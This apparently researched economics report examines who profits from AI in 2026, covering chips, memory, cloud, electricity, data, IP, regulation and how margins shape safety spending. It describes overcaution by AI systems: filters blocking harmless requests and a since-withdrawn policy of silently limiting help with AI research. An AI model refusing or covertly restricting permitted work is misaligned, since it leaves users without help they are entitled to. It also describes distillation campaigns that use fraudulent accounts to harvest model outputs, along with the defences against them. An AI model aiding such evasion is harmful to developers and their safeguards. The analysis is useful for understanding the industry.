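SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 because memory is becoming harder to make and factories take a long time to build (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*). It plans to have one new factory at full capacity by the end of 2026, and to invest much more in 2027, when the first phase of another begins operating. The forecast is plausible, but SK Hynix benefits if customers believe it, because customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts. An 80 percent margin also gives all three companies a strong reason to build more factories, and previous memory booms ended because companies did so.

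*SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that long contracts and limited supply are, for now, replacing the memory industry's old pattern of boom and bust. Such contracts could keep a supplier's margin high for a while after the shortage ends, but not forever if new factories produce more memory than customers need.

### Cloud computing and electricity

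Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy chips and rent out time on them. SemiAnalysis's Brookhart said an operating margin of 40 percent was at least as good as theirs, implying that even the best of them earn less operating profit per dollar of revenue than Nvidia, TSMC or SK Hynix.

Some of what cloud companies earn from AI developers comes from their better credit and has little to do with the chip shortage. In the discussion summarized by 许, SemiAnalysis's Ontiveros said that data center builders could not borrow against a contract with Anthropic alone because lenders doubted its credit, so Anthropic had to go through larger companies that lenders trusted. He expects this to change after Anthropic's share sale, when it should have more than $200 billion in cash and could deal with builders directly. If he is right, the cloud companies will lose this advantage before the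 chip shortage ends.

The cloud companies will still have customers that Anthropic wants to reach. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of them. These companies can therefore profit from Claude both by renting out compute and by selling the model, but outsiders can't calculate the total.

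Electricity is also scarce. "Every data center is power constrained," Nvidia told investors in February on its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). But power companies had a net margin of only 13 percent in January, and regulators limit what many of them can charge. If the price can't rise enough to balance supply and demand, customers wait for a connection, and a company that already owns a connected site can charge a premium for it.

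A shortage of power can also raise the price of efficient chips. Suppose a developer has a 100-megawatt site and can earn $60 million a year per megawatt with the best chips, but only $30 million with chips that do half as much work per watt. The better chips bring in an extra $3 billion a year, so the developer would pay up to that much more for them. Nvidia advertises its products in these terms, citing tests in which one of its newer systems did up to 50 times as much work per watt as its Hopper generation. Scarce electricity can therefore increase Nvidia's margin instead of a power company's.

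Developers can bypass the grid by building their own gas-fired power stations, but GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers were already waiting years for delivery in 2025. Like memory makers, turbine makers have few competitors and full order books, but they would be left with idle factories if they expanded and demand then fell.

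### Do developers gain or lose from scarce compute?

Narayanan and Kapur don't think the shortage will let developers raise their margins, because they expect new data centers and better algorithms to end it. They add that some of the recent demand came from wasteful practices such as token leaderboards, which rank people by how much AI they use. Companies can drop such practices immediately, so part of the shortage could disappear long before any new factory opens.

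Better algorithms, however, may not reduce the rent on chips. Suppose new software lets the chips in the earlier example do 40 billion tasks instead of 20 billion. The price of a task falls from $40 to $20, so customers get twice as many tasks for the same $800 billion. The chips cost the same to run as before, so their owners still collect $740 billion in rent. But another doubling would end the shortage, because customers would not want 80 billion tasks even for free.

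In the capacity game described earlier, scarcity helps developers because one whose chips are all busy has no reason to undercut a rival. SemiAnalysis's figures are consistent with this. Its analysts calculate that Anthropic's yearly revenue from each megawatt used for inference rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year, and Ontiveros expects additional compute to turn directly into revenue. But the analysts attribute the rise to better hardware, software and models, which could have raised revenue per megawatt without any shortage.

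Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect hardware suppliers and the businesses that use AI to gain the most. The third-quarter results support their forecast about suppliers. Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix together made about $168 billion in operating profit, while OpenAI and Anthropic together lost money. Some of that profit came from phones and other products unrelated to AI, but most of Nvidia's did not, since data centers brought in 93 percent of its revenue.

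Restrepo finds that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, but he assumes a growing supply of compute without modeling the companies that build it. His result is therefore compatible with competing suppliers building as many machines as anyone wants and earning only a normal return on them.

### Who signed before prices rose

Much of the disagreement is about contracts. Suppose one developer leases compute for three years at $3 a task, and another rents by the month. A shortage then pushes the market price of a task, and of the compute needed to do it, to $40. The first developer now makes $37 on every task, while the second makes nothing. The shortage supports the first developer's margin until its lease runs out, when the compute's owner can ask for the full $40.

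Anthropic is in between, since it has long contracts but had to buy extra compute at higher short-term prices in the third quarter. Its recent long contracts look expensive too. Ontiveros put Anthropic's agreement with the data center company Nscale at about $100 billion per gigawatt, or $100 million per megawatt. If that covers five years, a megawatt costs $20 million a year. An 85 percent inference margin on annual revenue of $60 million per megawatt implies that Anthropic now pays about $9 million. At $20 million, the margin would fall to 67 percent, unless the new chips brought in more revenue per megawatt, which they may well do.

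Ontiveros also noted that $500 billion of commitments would buy only about five gigawatts at the Nscale price, and that Anthropic had contracted for noticeably more. The difference could come from lower prices in older contracts, or from the agreements that Anthropic can cancel at 90 days' notice, which add capacity but little to its commitments.

SK Hynix is signing contracts that protect it from falling memory prices. It has long-term agreements with 14 large customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually last five years, and the price follows the market only within an agreed range. Suppose the range is $80 to $120. If the market price rises to $200, the customer pays only $120. If it drops to $40 after new factories open, the customer still pays $80, so SK Hynix keeps earning rent from the shortage after it has ended.

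*엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026) reports that memory became more expensive after Nvidia had agreed on prices with its customers, and even Nvidia could not easily raise those prices. So it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the following quarter. On expected revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce gross profit by about $4.4 billion.

Nvidia plans to include the higher costs in the price of new orders and to earn a margin of 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. That target is consistent with passing on the whole increase to the companies that buy its systems, which will try to recover it from AI developers. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a margin of 75 percent. If parts become $3.50 more expensive, the margin falls to 71.5 percent. If Nvidia then raises the price by $3.50, it makes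 $75 per system as before, but its margin only rises to 72.5 percent because the price is now $103.50.

Nvidia has also been reserving supplies for itself. Its commitments to suppliers were $95.2 billion in January, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. By August they had reached $279 billion, mostly for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*. By November they had reached $390 billion. This gives Nvidia an advantage over smaller chip designers, which may have a good design but be unable to get memory for it. But if demand for AI falls, Nvidia will owe money for parts it can't use.

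### Chips of their own

A developer that designs its own chips can avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Google designs chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would develop chips with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into products.

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on Nvidia systems that cost Nvidia $5 billion to make. If it designed its own chips instead, it would pay the same $5 billion for manufacturing and parts, perhaps another $5 billion to a partner like Broadcom, and $2 billion to its engineers, saving $8 billion a year. It would break even if each chip did only 56 percent as much work as Nvidia's and it had to buy many more of them.

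A small developer could not spread the $2 billion over enough chips. Less efficient chips also waste electricity, which matters more when power is scarce. A developer's own chips need the same memory as Nvidia's and are usually made in the same factories. Designing its own chips can therefore reduce the markup a developer pays because of Nvidia's market power, but it does little about the memory shortage.

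Anthropic gets some of the same benefit without designing chips. It runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and can move work to whichever is cheapest. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis thinks developers whose models write the best software will profit first from new hardware, because they can adapt their systems to it sooner. If so, AI is making it easier to switch away from Nvidia, much as AI agents may make it easier to switch away from Oracle.

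Anthropic's $161 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom also reduce its reliance on cloud companies. Leasing the machines directly avoids the markup a cloud company would add and fixes the cost for five years. That will be a bargain if compute stays scarce, but if the price of compute halves in 2028, Anthropic will be paying twice as much as a rival that waited.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, plans to go further and build a chip factory called Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the factory's capacity, but Wei said TSMC would have to run it. A rival chip factory would threaten TSMC's near-monopoly more directly than any new chip design, but only if its owner could learn to run it as well as TSMC runs its own.

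### Record profits and falling shares

Chip companies' shares dropped sharply in the fall of 2026, although their profits were still rising. On October 15, the day TSMC reported a record quarter, Taiwanese shares had already fallen 3.41 percent, led by technology companies, according to Focus Taiwan. SK Hynix announced that it would return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, partly because it thought its share price was too low for its earnings.

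A low share price makes sense if investors expect the earnings to be temporary. If investors require a 10 percent annual return, a company that will earn $100 billion a year forever is worth $1 trillion, while one that will earn the same profit for only four years is worth $317 billion. Investors who believed that SK Hynix's rent would end with the shortage would pay much less for its shares than for those of a company with equal profits and a lasting monopoly.

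But investors may also have worried that customers could not keep paying. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of other companies' obligations, mostly for a campus in Ohio that will house chips leased to OpenAI. Nvidia had also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers. According to Fortune, these guarantees and investments had weighed on Nvidia's share price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, called the investments low-risk. However, if OpenAI could not pay for the Ohio chips, Nvidia could both lose a customer and have to cover some of its debts.

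If chipmakers' profits fall because new factories end the shortage, developers will pay less for compute, and those without expensive long contracts will benefit immediately. If profits fall because developers run out of money and cancel orders, compute will also become cheap, but fewer developers will be left to use it. By November there was little sign of cancelled orders. Nvidia had forecast in August that its revenue would grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028 (Financial News, 2026), and it raised that forecast three months later, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

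## Data, intellectual property and regulation

A developer that can get all the chips it needs may still be unable to match a leading model. That model's developer may have training data that nobody else can collect, the law may stop others from copying its work, or regulators may keep competitors out of the market.

### What customers' data is worth

When a programmer accepts, edits or rejects code that Claude wrote, Anthropic could learn what programmers want. Records of these choices could improve the next model, which would attract more customers and so produce more records. People in the industry call this a *flywheel*. A strong flywheel would make premise 2 false, because the leading model would become harder to substitute with every customer it gained.

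Narayanan and Kapur write that the flywheel has been much discussed but has not yet happened. Businesses have been reluctant to let developers train on their documents or on records of what agents do in their systems. That could change quickly, because one willing customer in each industry may be enough. If one insurer traded its claims records for a discount, the developer could train a model to handle claims and sell it to every other insurer.

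Extra data is worth less the more a developer already has. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the part of a model's prediction error that more text can remove shrinks in proportion to

*D^(−0.28)*

where *D* is the amount of text. Twice as much text therefore removes about 18 percent of that error, and ten times as much removes about 48 percent. Customer records may be worth more per word than ordinary text, so this is only a rough guide to their value.

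There is little sign of a strong data flywheel in the market. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, yet Anthropic took in $7 billion more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Having many programming customers did not protect Anthropic either, since OpenAI won most of Rippling's coding work within five months. Moonshot came close to matching both companies with a small fraction of their business.

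Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is data written by models. This works best when a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can attempt a million programming problems, and the developer can train on the attempts that pass the tests, without needing customer data. No such test exists for negotiating a lease, so a record of what experienced lawyers changed in a draft is much harder to replace. The data advantage should therefore last longest in work that depends on judgment and leaves few public records.

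A rival can also gain some of a stronger model's data advantage by training on its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. If OpenAI's customers had helped improve o1, Alibaba's model gained some of that benefit too. But the researchers warned that relying too much on this method could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

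### Selling data instead of intelligence

If rival models converge, the remaining profit may come from selling data. Hedge funds compete fiercely, and nearly all pay Bloomberg or other vendors for financial data. OpenAI might similarly earn little from selling intelligence but a lot from selling its records of conversations to other developers.

How much the owner of a data set can earn from AI developers depends on how it charges them. Suppose five developers sell identical models at their running cost of $3 a task, and the data would make any of the models worth $5 more per task. If all five can buy the data, none will pay a flat $1 billion for it, because competition would push the price of the improved model back to $3. But if the owner charged a royalty of $5 per task, the developers would all sell at $8, and on 6 billion tasks a year the owner would collect $30 billion. Hedge funds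 can afford flat subscriptions for data because they analyze it differently, so some still make money after paying.

The comparison with Bloomberg has other weaknesses. Many of the most valuable records belong to customers, and a developer that sold them without permission would break its contracts. Bloomberg's subscribers also need new prices every day, whereas a developer needs to buy an archive of conversations only once.

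Developers have paid modest sums for data so far. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year.

Copyright claims can cost more. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. Anthropic now makes that much revenue in eight days, but a payment of that size would bankrupt most start-ups. A newcomer could avoid the problem by buying the books, because the judge in that case ruled that training on lawfully bought copies was fair use. Other judges may disagree, and CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop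 federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that US developers still face many lawsuits from media organizations and artists. If the developers lose, licenses could become a large fixed cost that OpenAI can afford but most newcomers can't.

### What the law protects

US copyright law requires a human author. It protects Photoshop because people wrote it, but a computer sets a model's parameters during training, so the parameters may not qualify. For the same reason, it is doubtful that a developer has any copyright in its model's answers.

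| Protection | What it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Code that people wrote; possibly the parameters | A similar model that a rival trains for itself |
| Patent | A new method or device, usually for 20 years | The inventor must publish it, and can rarely see whether a rival uses it |
| Trade secret | Parameters, data and methods that the developer takes reasonable steps to hide | Independent discovery, reverse engineering and anything already public |
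| Terms of service | What customers may do with the model's answers | People who never agreed to the terms, and companies that courts can't reach |

Patents have mattered little. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most language models, and OpenAI and others built their businesses on it anyway.

Developers therefore rely mainly on secrecy, which a single leak can end. The model in the earlier example cost $10 billion and brought in $2.5 billion a month above its running costs. If someone posts its parameters online after two months, hosts can soon sell the same model for little more than the cost of compute, leaving the developer $5 billion short of recovering its investment. American hosts would risk a lawsuit for using a stolen trade secret, so some customers would probably stay with the developer. But others who had copies could keep using them, as people did after LLaMA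 leaked.

Spies and dishonest employees are a more serious threat than hobbyists. In written testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood described Chinese companies and state-backed operatives as increasingly aggressive in trying to steal American AI. If someone steals a model's parameters when its developer has a better model almost ready, the developer might lose only a few months' profit. The theft of research methods could do more lasting damage, because a rival could use them to build its own next model.

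### Action against distillation

According to AsiaOne, distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. These restrictions are hard to enforce. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

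The practice continued after Anthropic's public accusations in February. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, over nine times the February total for three other companies. At the token count and price used earlier, the answers would have cost only about $11 million.

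The US government has mostly responded with warnings and proposals. In April, a House committee approved a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation campaigns and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies. A second House bill, introduced in October, would have the government develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation. But as of October, the government had not put any Chinese model developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

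Sanctions would raise a legal problem. SUN MEDIA, a Taiwanese news service, reports criticism that the April bill relies too heavily on violations of terms of service. Each company writes these private contracts and can change them at any time, so they are an unclear basis for federal penalties. China's commerce ministry calls distillation common practice. It has promised countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

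Technical defenses seem to have achieved more. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on several recent models, accounts opened since August 31 can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation and still have the model use its previous reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to everyone. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Even after a 90 percent cut, a campaign as large as Alibaba's could collect about as much data as 15 million exchanges used to provide, which is almost the February total.

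Evidence from a Chinese developer suggests that defenses against distillation work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The source is anonymous but has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. Z.ai did release a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. Engineering can therefore make up for some of the lost data.

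Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' operations called it one factor among several. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, said that distillation lets China keep up for 5 to 10 percent of what American companies spend. Epoch AI's estimate of one-eleventh for Kimi K2.5's training compute is similar, but some of that saving came from better methods that anyone could use.

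Defenses also inconvenience paying customers. Anthropic says some developers had to change their software, and its filters may block up to 0.1 percent of harmless requests. There is a limit to what customers will accept. In June, Willison (2026) criticized Anthropic for a policy of silently limiting Claude's help with some AI research, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers.

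### Compliance as a cost of entry

Part of the cost of complying with regulation is fixed. If a law required $20 million a year of testing and paperwork, the cost would be 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million a year.

Such a law can raise the profits of the companies that have to pay for it. In the earlier entry example, seven developers each earned $0.8 billion more than they needed for research and training. If a new law cost each of them $1 billion a year, all seven would lose money and one would leave. The other six would then raise the price of a task from $10.13 to $11.14, and each would make about $15 billion a year after paying for compliance. But if each of the seven had started with a surplus of $2 billion, none would have left, and the law would have cost each of them $1 billion.

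Licensing is a stronger barrier, because a newcomer can't sell anything until a regulator approves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licenses for the most capable models in testimony to the US Senate in 2023, but the United States has not adopted the idea. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order in June set up voluntary security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

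Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion. For developers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be most of a small company's yearly revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

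The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties, such as testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents, for the most powerful models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, far more than most start-ups use. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market could affect prices more than its power to impose fines. If it barred a leading open model because the developer had not done the required tests, European hosts would have to stop offering the model, and closed developers could charge their European customers more.

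### Export controls

Export controls can keep a rival from catching up without regulating what it sells. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad because they could not import them. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it can no longer rent any of these chips abroad.

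A delay of that length could be worth a lot to American developers. In the example of the $10 billion model, a six-month lead earned a profit of $5 billion, and a twelve-month lead would earn $20 billion. But the leader earns the extra $15 billion only if no other American developer catches up first. The rule does not restrain competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the price war of 2026 was largely between OpenAI and Anthropic.

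The rule may also make compute cheaper for American developers. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have begun approaching US clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rent on an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The 7 percent fall could have other causes, but a rule that removes some bidders should lower rents.

China proposed its own controls on October 16. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the overseas deployment of restricted models. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies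 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

If officials readily approve open releases, the draft will have little effect on prices. If they start refusing to approve the strongest models, hosts outside China will be limited to the models they already run. Chinese developers could still sell access through their own interfaces, probably at higher prices than they can charge when every host has the same model. Controls meant to protect Chinese technology could therefore raise profits for closed developers in both countries.

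### Do developers want rules that exclude rivals?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The compliance example shows why a large developer might want such rules. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

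California's 2025 law on frontier AI supports Amodei's reply, because it does little to keep strong competitors out. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Moonshot was below that threshold in June 2026, when it was about to release the world's best open model.

The charge is more convincing for measures against Chinese developers. Anthropic has consistently supported export controls, which directly handicap companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude. Anthropic argues that distilled models lack safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That danger can be real even though Anthropic profits from reducing it. Successful controls will raise the price of AI labor whatever the motive for them, so they have to be justified by the harm they prevent.

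### Rules that lower profits

Other rules make it easier for rivals to win customers. The EU's Data Act bans charges for switching cloud providers from January 12, 2027, which removes one source of the lock-in that helped cloud companies stay profitable. A similar rule for AI could require developers to hand over a customer's stored memory and instructions in a form a rival's model can use.

Xu and colleagues' model shows how such a rule would work. In the earlier example, a developer could keep a customer whose experience with its model was worth $25,000. If the customer could take $20,000 of that experience to a rival, only $5,000 would be left to keep the customer from switching, and the developer would earn more by charging a high fee and letting the customer leave. They also find that portable experience can remove the harm that a law requiring full disclosure might otherwise do. Subsidies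 are less reliable, because in some cases a developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy its customers receive.

Antitrust authorities can also act against lock-in. Narayanan and Kapur point out that long contracts are easy for these authorities to see. But the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have so far concentrated on the industry's lower layers, such as chips and models, while lock-in is more likely to come from agents and other products built on top of them. Narayanan and Kapur want portability standards soon, before lock-in becomes harder to undo.

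## What profit margins do to safety spending

Rules that make it easier for customers to switch developers would save them money, but lower profits could also affect how much care developers take. Suppose testing a model for dangers to the public adds 10 cents to the $3 cost of a task. If rivals skip the tests and sell the same work for $3, a careful developer must either charge $3.10 and lose its customers or charge $3 and lose 10 cents on every task. By this argument, thin margins lead developers to cut precautions.

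An opposing argument is that the prospect of large profits discourages safety testing. If the first developer to finish a powerful model will earn hundreds of billions of dollars and the second will earn little, an extra month of testing could cost a developer almost all of that profit. A developer has much less reason to hurry if all developers will soon have equally good models and earn the same thin margin.

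Both arguments can be right because they concern different profits. A developer has something to lose in a disaster if it will earn profits whether or not it comes first, but profits that go only to the winner give it a reason to take risks.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and *1 − e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The paper calls *e* enmity, but for companies it can stand for the share of the value a company loses by not coming first.

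If no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, each chooses

*s = μ ÷ (e × n)*

where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, which matters more when losing is costly. The price is a more dangerous AI if it would have won anyway, and that is less likely when it has many rivals. With *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

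| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losing teams get nothing (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Losing teams get half the value (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

The size of the prize in dollars doesn't affect the safety level teams choose here. If success became twice as valuable to winners and losers alike, every team would choose the same level as before.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to three AI developers. Each has a business that will be valuable whoever leads, and all three compete for an additional prize. A developer will slow down by a month only if this reduces the risk of catastrophe by at least

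*N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 7.5 percent and *π* at one half, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. A rule that slowed all three equally would be worth adopting at 0.25 percent, because nobody would lose ground.

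When the prize is half of the industry's value, developers in Gan's example put 50 percent of their compute into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. When the prize is a quarter of the value, they put in 8 percent and the chance falls to 49 percent. These figures are illustrations. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and chose *κ* to produce the 50 percent, so the model can't show that competition for the prize is why real developers move fast.

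If copying eliminated the profits from leading, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example would fall to 12 percent. But rivals usually need months to match a new model, and investors are still paying for the chance of a longer lead.

There is also a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. The data did not support the prediction that the level of risk would matter. A two-player game is weak evidence of how a company would behave, since boards and lawyers also influence a company's decisions, but the result suggests watching the developers that are losing as closely as the leader.

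### Banks with less to lose

Economists have studied the effect of thin margins on risk most closely in banking. A bank's *charter value* is the profit it expects to earn by staying in business, which it loses if regulators close it. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether growing competition had reduced American banks' charter values and so led them to take more risk. Deposit insurance protected the banks' depositors from losses during this period.

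Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, worked out when a bank will be careful. It makes prudent loans as long as

*extra profit expected from gambling now ≤ chance that the gamble fails × value of future profits*

Suppose a bank expects to make an extra $30 million this year from risky property loans that have a 10 percent chance of ruining it. If its future profits are worth $1 billion, the risk of ruin costs it $100 million on average, so it avoids the loans. If competition reduces those future profits to $200 million, the risk costs it only $20 million on average, so it makes the loans.

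*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) found strong evidence for this effect. American states opened their markets to banks from other states at different times in the 1980s and 1990s, and a bank faced more new competition when the newly admitted banks came from a nearby state. Among the 446 bank holding companies studied, when a company went from fairly low to fairly high exposure to competition, the volatility of its shares and its expected loss on its worst days each rose by about 50 percent. Competition also reduced profits and charter values, as the theory predicts.

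Some economists expect competition to make banks take less risk instead. Jiang and his co-authors summarize an argument by Boyd and De Nicoló that competition lowers interest rates on loans, which attracts safer borrowers and gives them less reason to gamble. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks with thin margins choose safer loans because they are already close to failure. The banks in the model still become more likely to fail, because lower margins leave them less able to absorb losses.

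The comparison between banks and AI developers is imperfect. Regulators close a bank that cannot repay its depositors, so a bank whose gamble fails reliably loses its future profits. An AI developer might survive a serious accident and keep selling its models, in which case the prospect of future profits would give it less reason to be careful.

### How much a developer will pay to avoid ruin

For a company that cares only about its own profits,

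*most it will pay for a precaution = cut in the chance of ruin × value of its future profits*

A company whose future profits are worth $10 billion will pay up to $100 million to cut its chance of ruin by one percentage point. A company whose future profits are worth $500 billion will pay up to $5 billion. Both would spend $50 million on a test that cut the risk by one point, but only the second would spend $1 billion. Falling profits should therefore threaten the most expensive precautions first.

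The formula depends on expected profits, so a developer with thin margins today may still have good reason to be careful. Investors value Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion. If that valuation is right, a precaution that cuts the risk of ruin by one percentage point is worth up to $10 billion to shareholders, about ten times Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could pay for it with money it has raised. A developer that investors had given up on would lack the money and have less reason to spend it on safety.

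The formula leaves out harm to everyone else. If a disaster would cost outsiders $10 trillion, cutting its chance by one point is worth another $100 billion to them. The company with $500 billion of future profits would pay only 5 percent of that $100 billion for the cut, and the company with $10 billion would pay only 0.1 percent. Higher profits bring a developer's spending closer to what the public would want, but it still falls far short.

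A developer will pay less for safety when its rivals are careless. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that another company will cause a disaster that ends everyone's business. The richer developer can then expect to keep only half of its $500 billion, so a one-percentage-point cut in its own risk is worth $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

Fear of losing their own profits can still be enough to make competitors slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies whose progress becomes dangerous once it outruns safety research. If developing at full speed raises a company's profits by 2 percent a month and lowers its rival's by 1 percent, and safety research advances half as fast as the companies can, the outcome depends on the constant risk of disaster that comes with getting ahead of safety research. Below 0.5 percent a month, no lasting slowdown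 is stable, because either company would do better by racing. Between 0.5 and 1 percent, the companies could settle into either racing or going slowly together. Above 1 percent, all-out racing is no longer stable.

A risk of 0.5 percent a month is nearly 6 percent a year. Two companies that cared only about profit could therefore keep racing at a level of risk that few people would accept from a power station. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier if the companies also counted the harm to society.

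The two race models give opposite results on whether openness makes a race safer. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, publishing every team's capability raises the risk with two teams from 50 to 67 percent when losing is worth nothing, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The teams in the first model choose their safety level only once, while the companies in the second can respond to each other. AI developers also make decisions repeatedly, so the second model is probably the better guide to whether developers should reveal what their unreleased models can do.

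### What customers will pay for

Competition can improve safety when the customer bears the risk. A bank will pay more for an AI agent that is less likely to delete its records, just as the client in the earlier contract example would pay up to $200 extra for a model that made fewer mistakes. The bank has no such reason to pay for a model that refuses to help somebody else design a weapon. It may even prefer a rival developer's model if those refusals sometimes interrupt harmless work.

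Competition can reduce public safety when customers want lenient safety checks, as some do in vehicle emissions testing. New York State licenses private garages to test cars, and drivers whose polluting cars pass may come back to the same garage for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages were especially likely to respond to competition with leniency, and additional competitors had an effect up to about the sixth.

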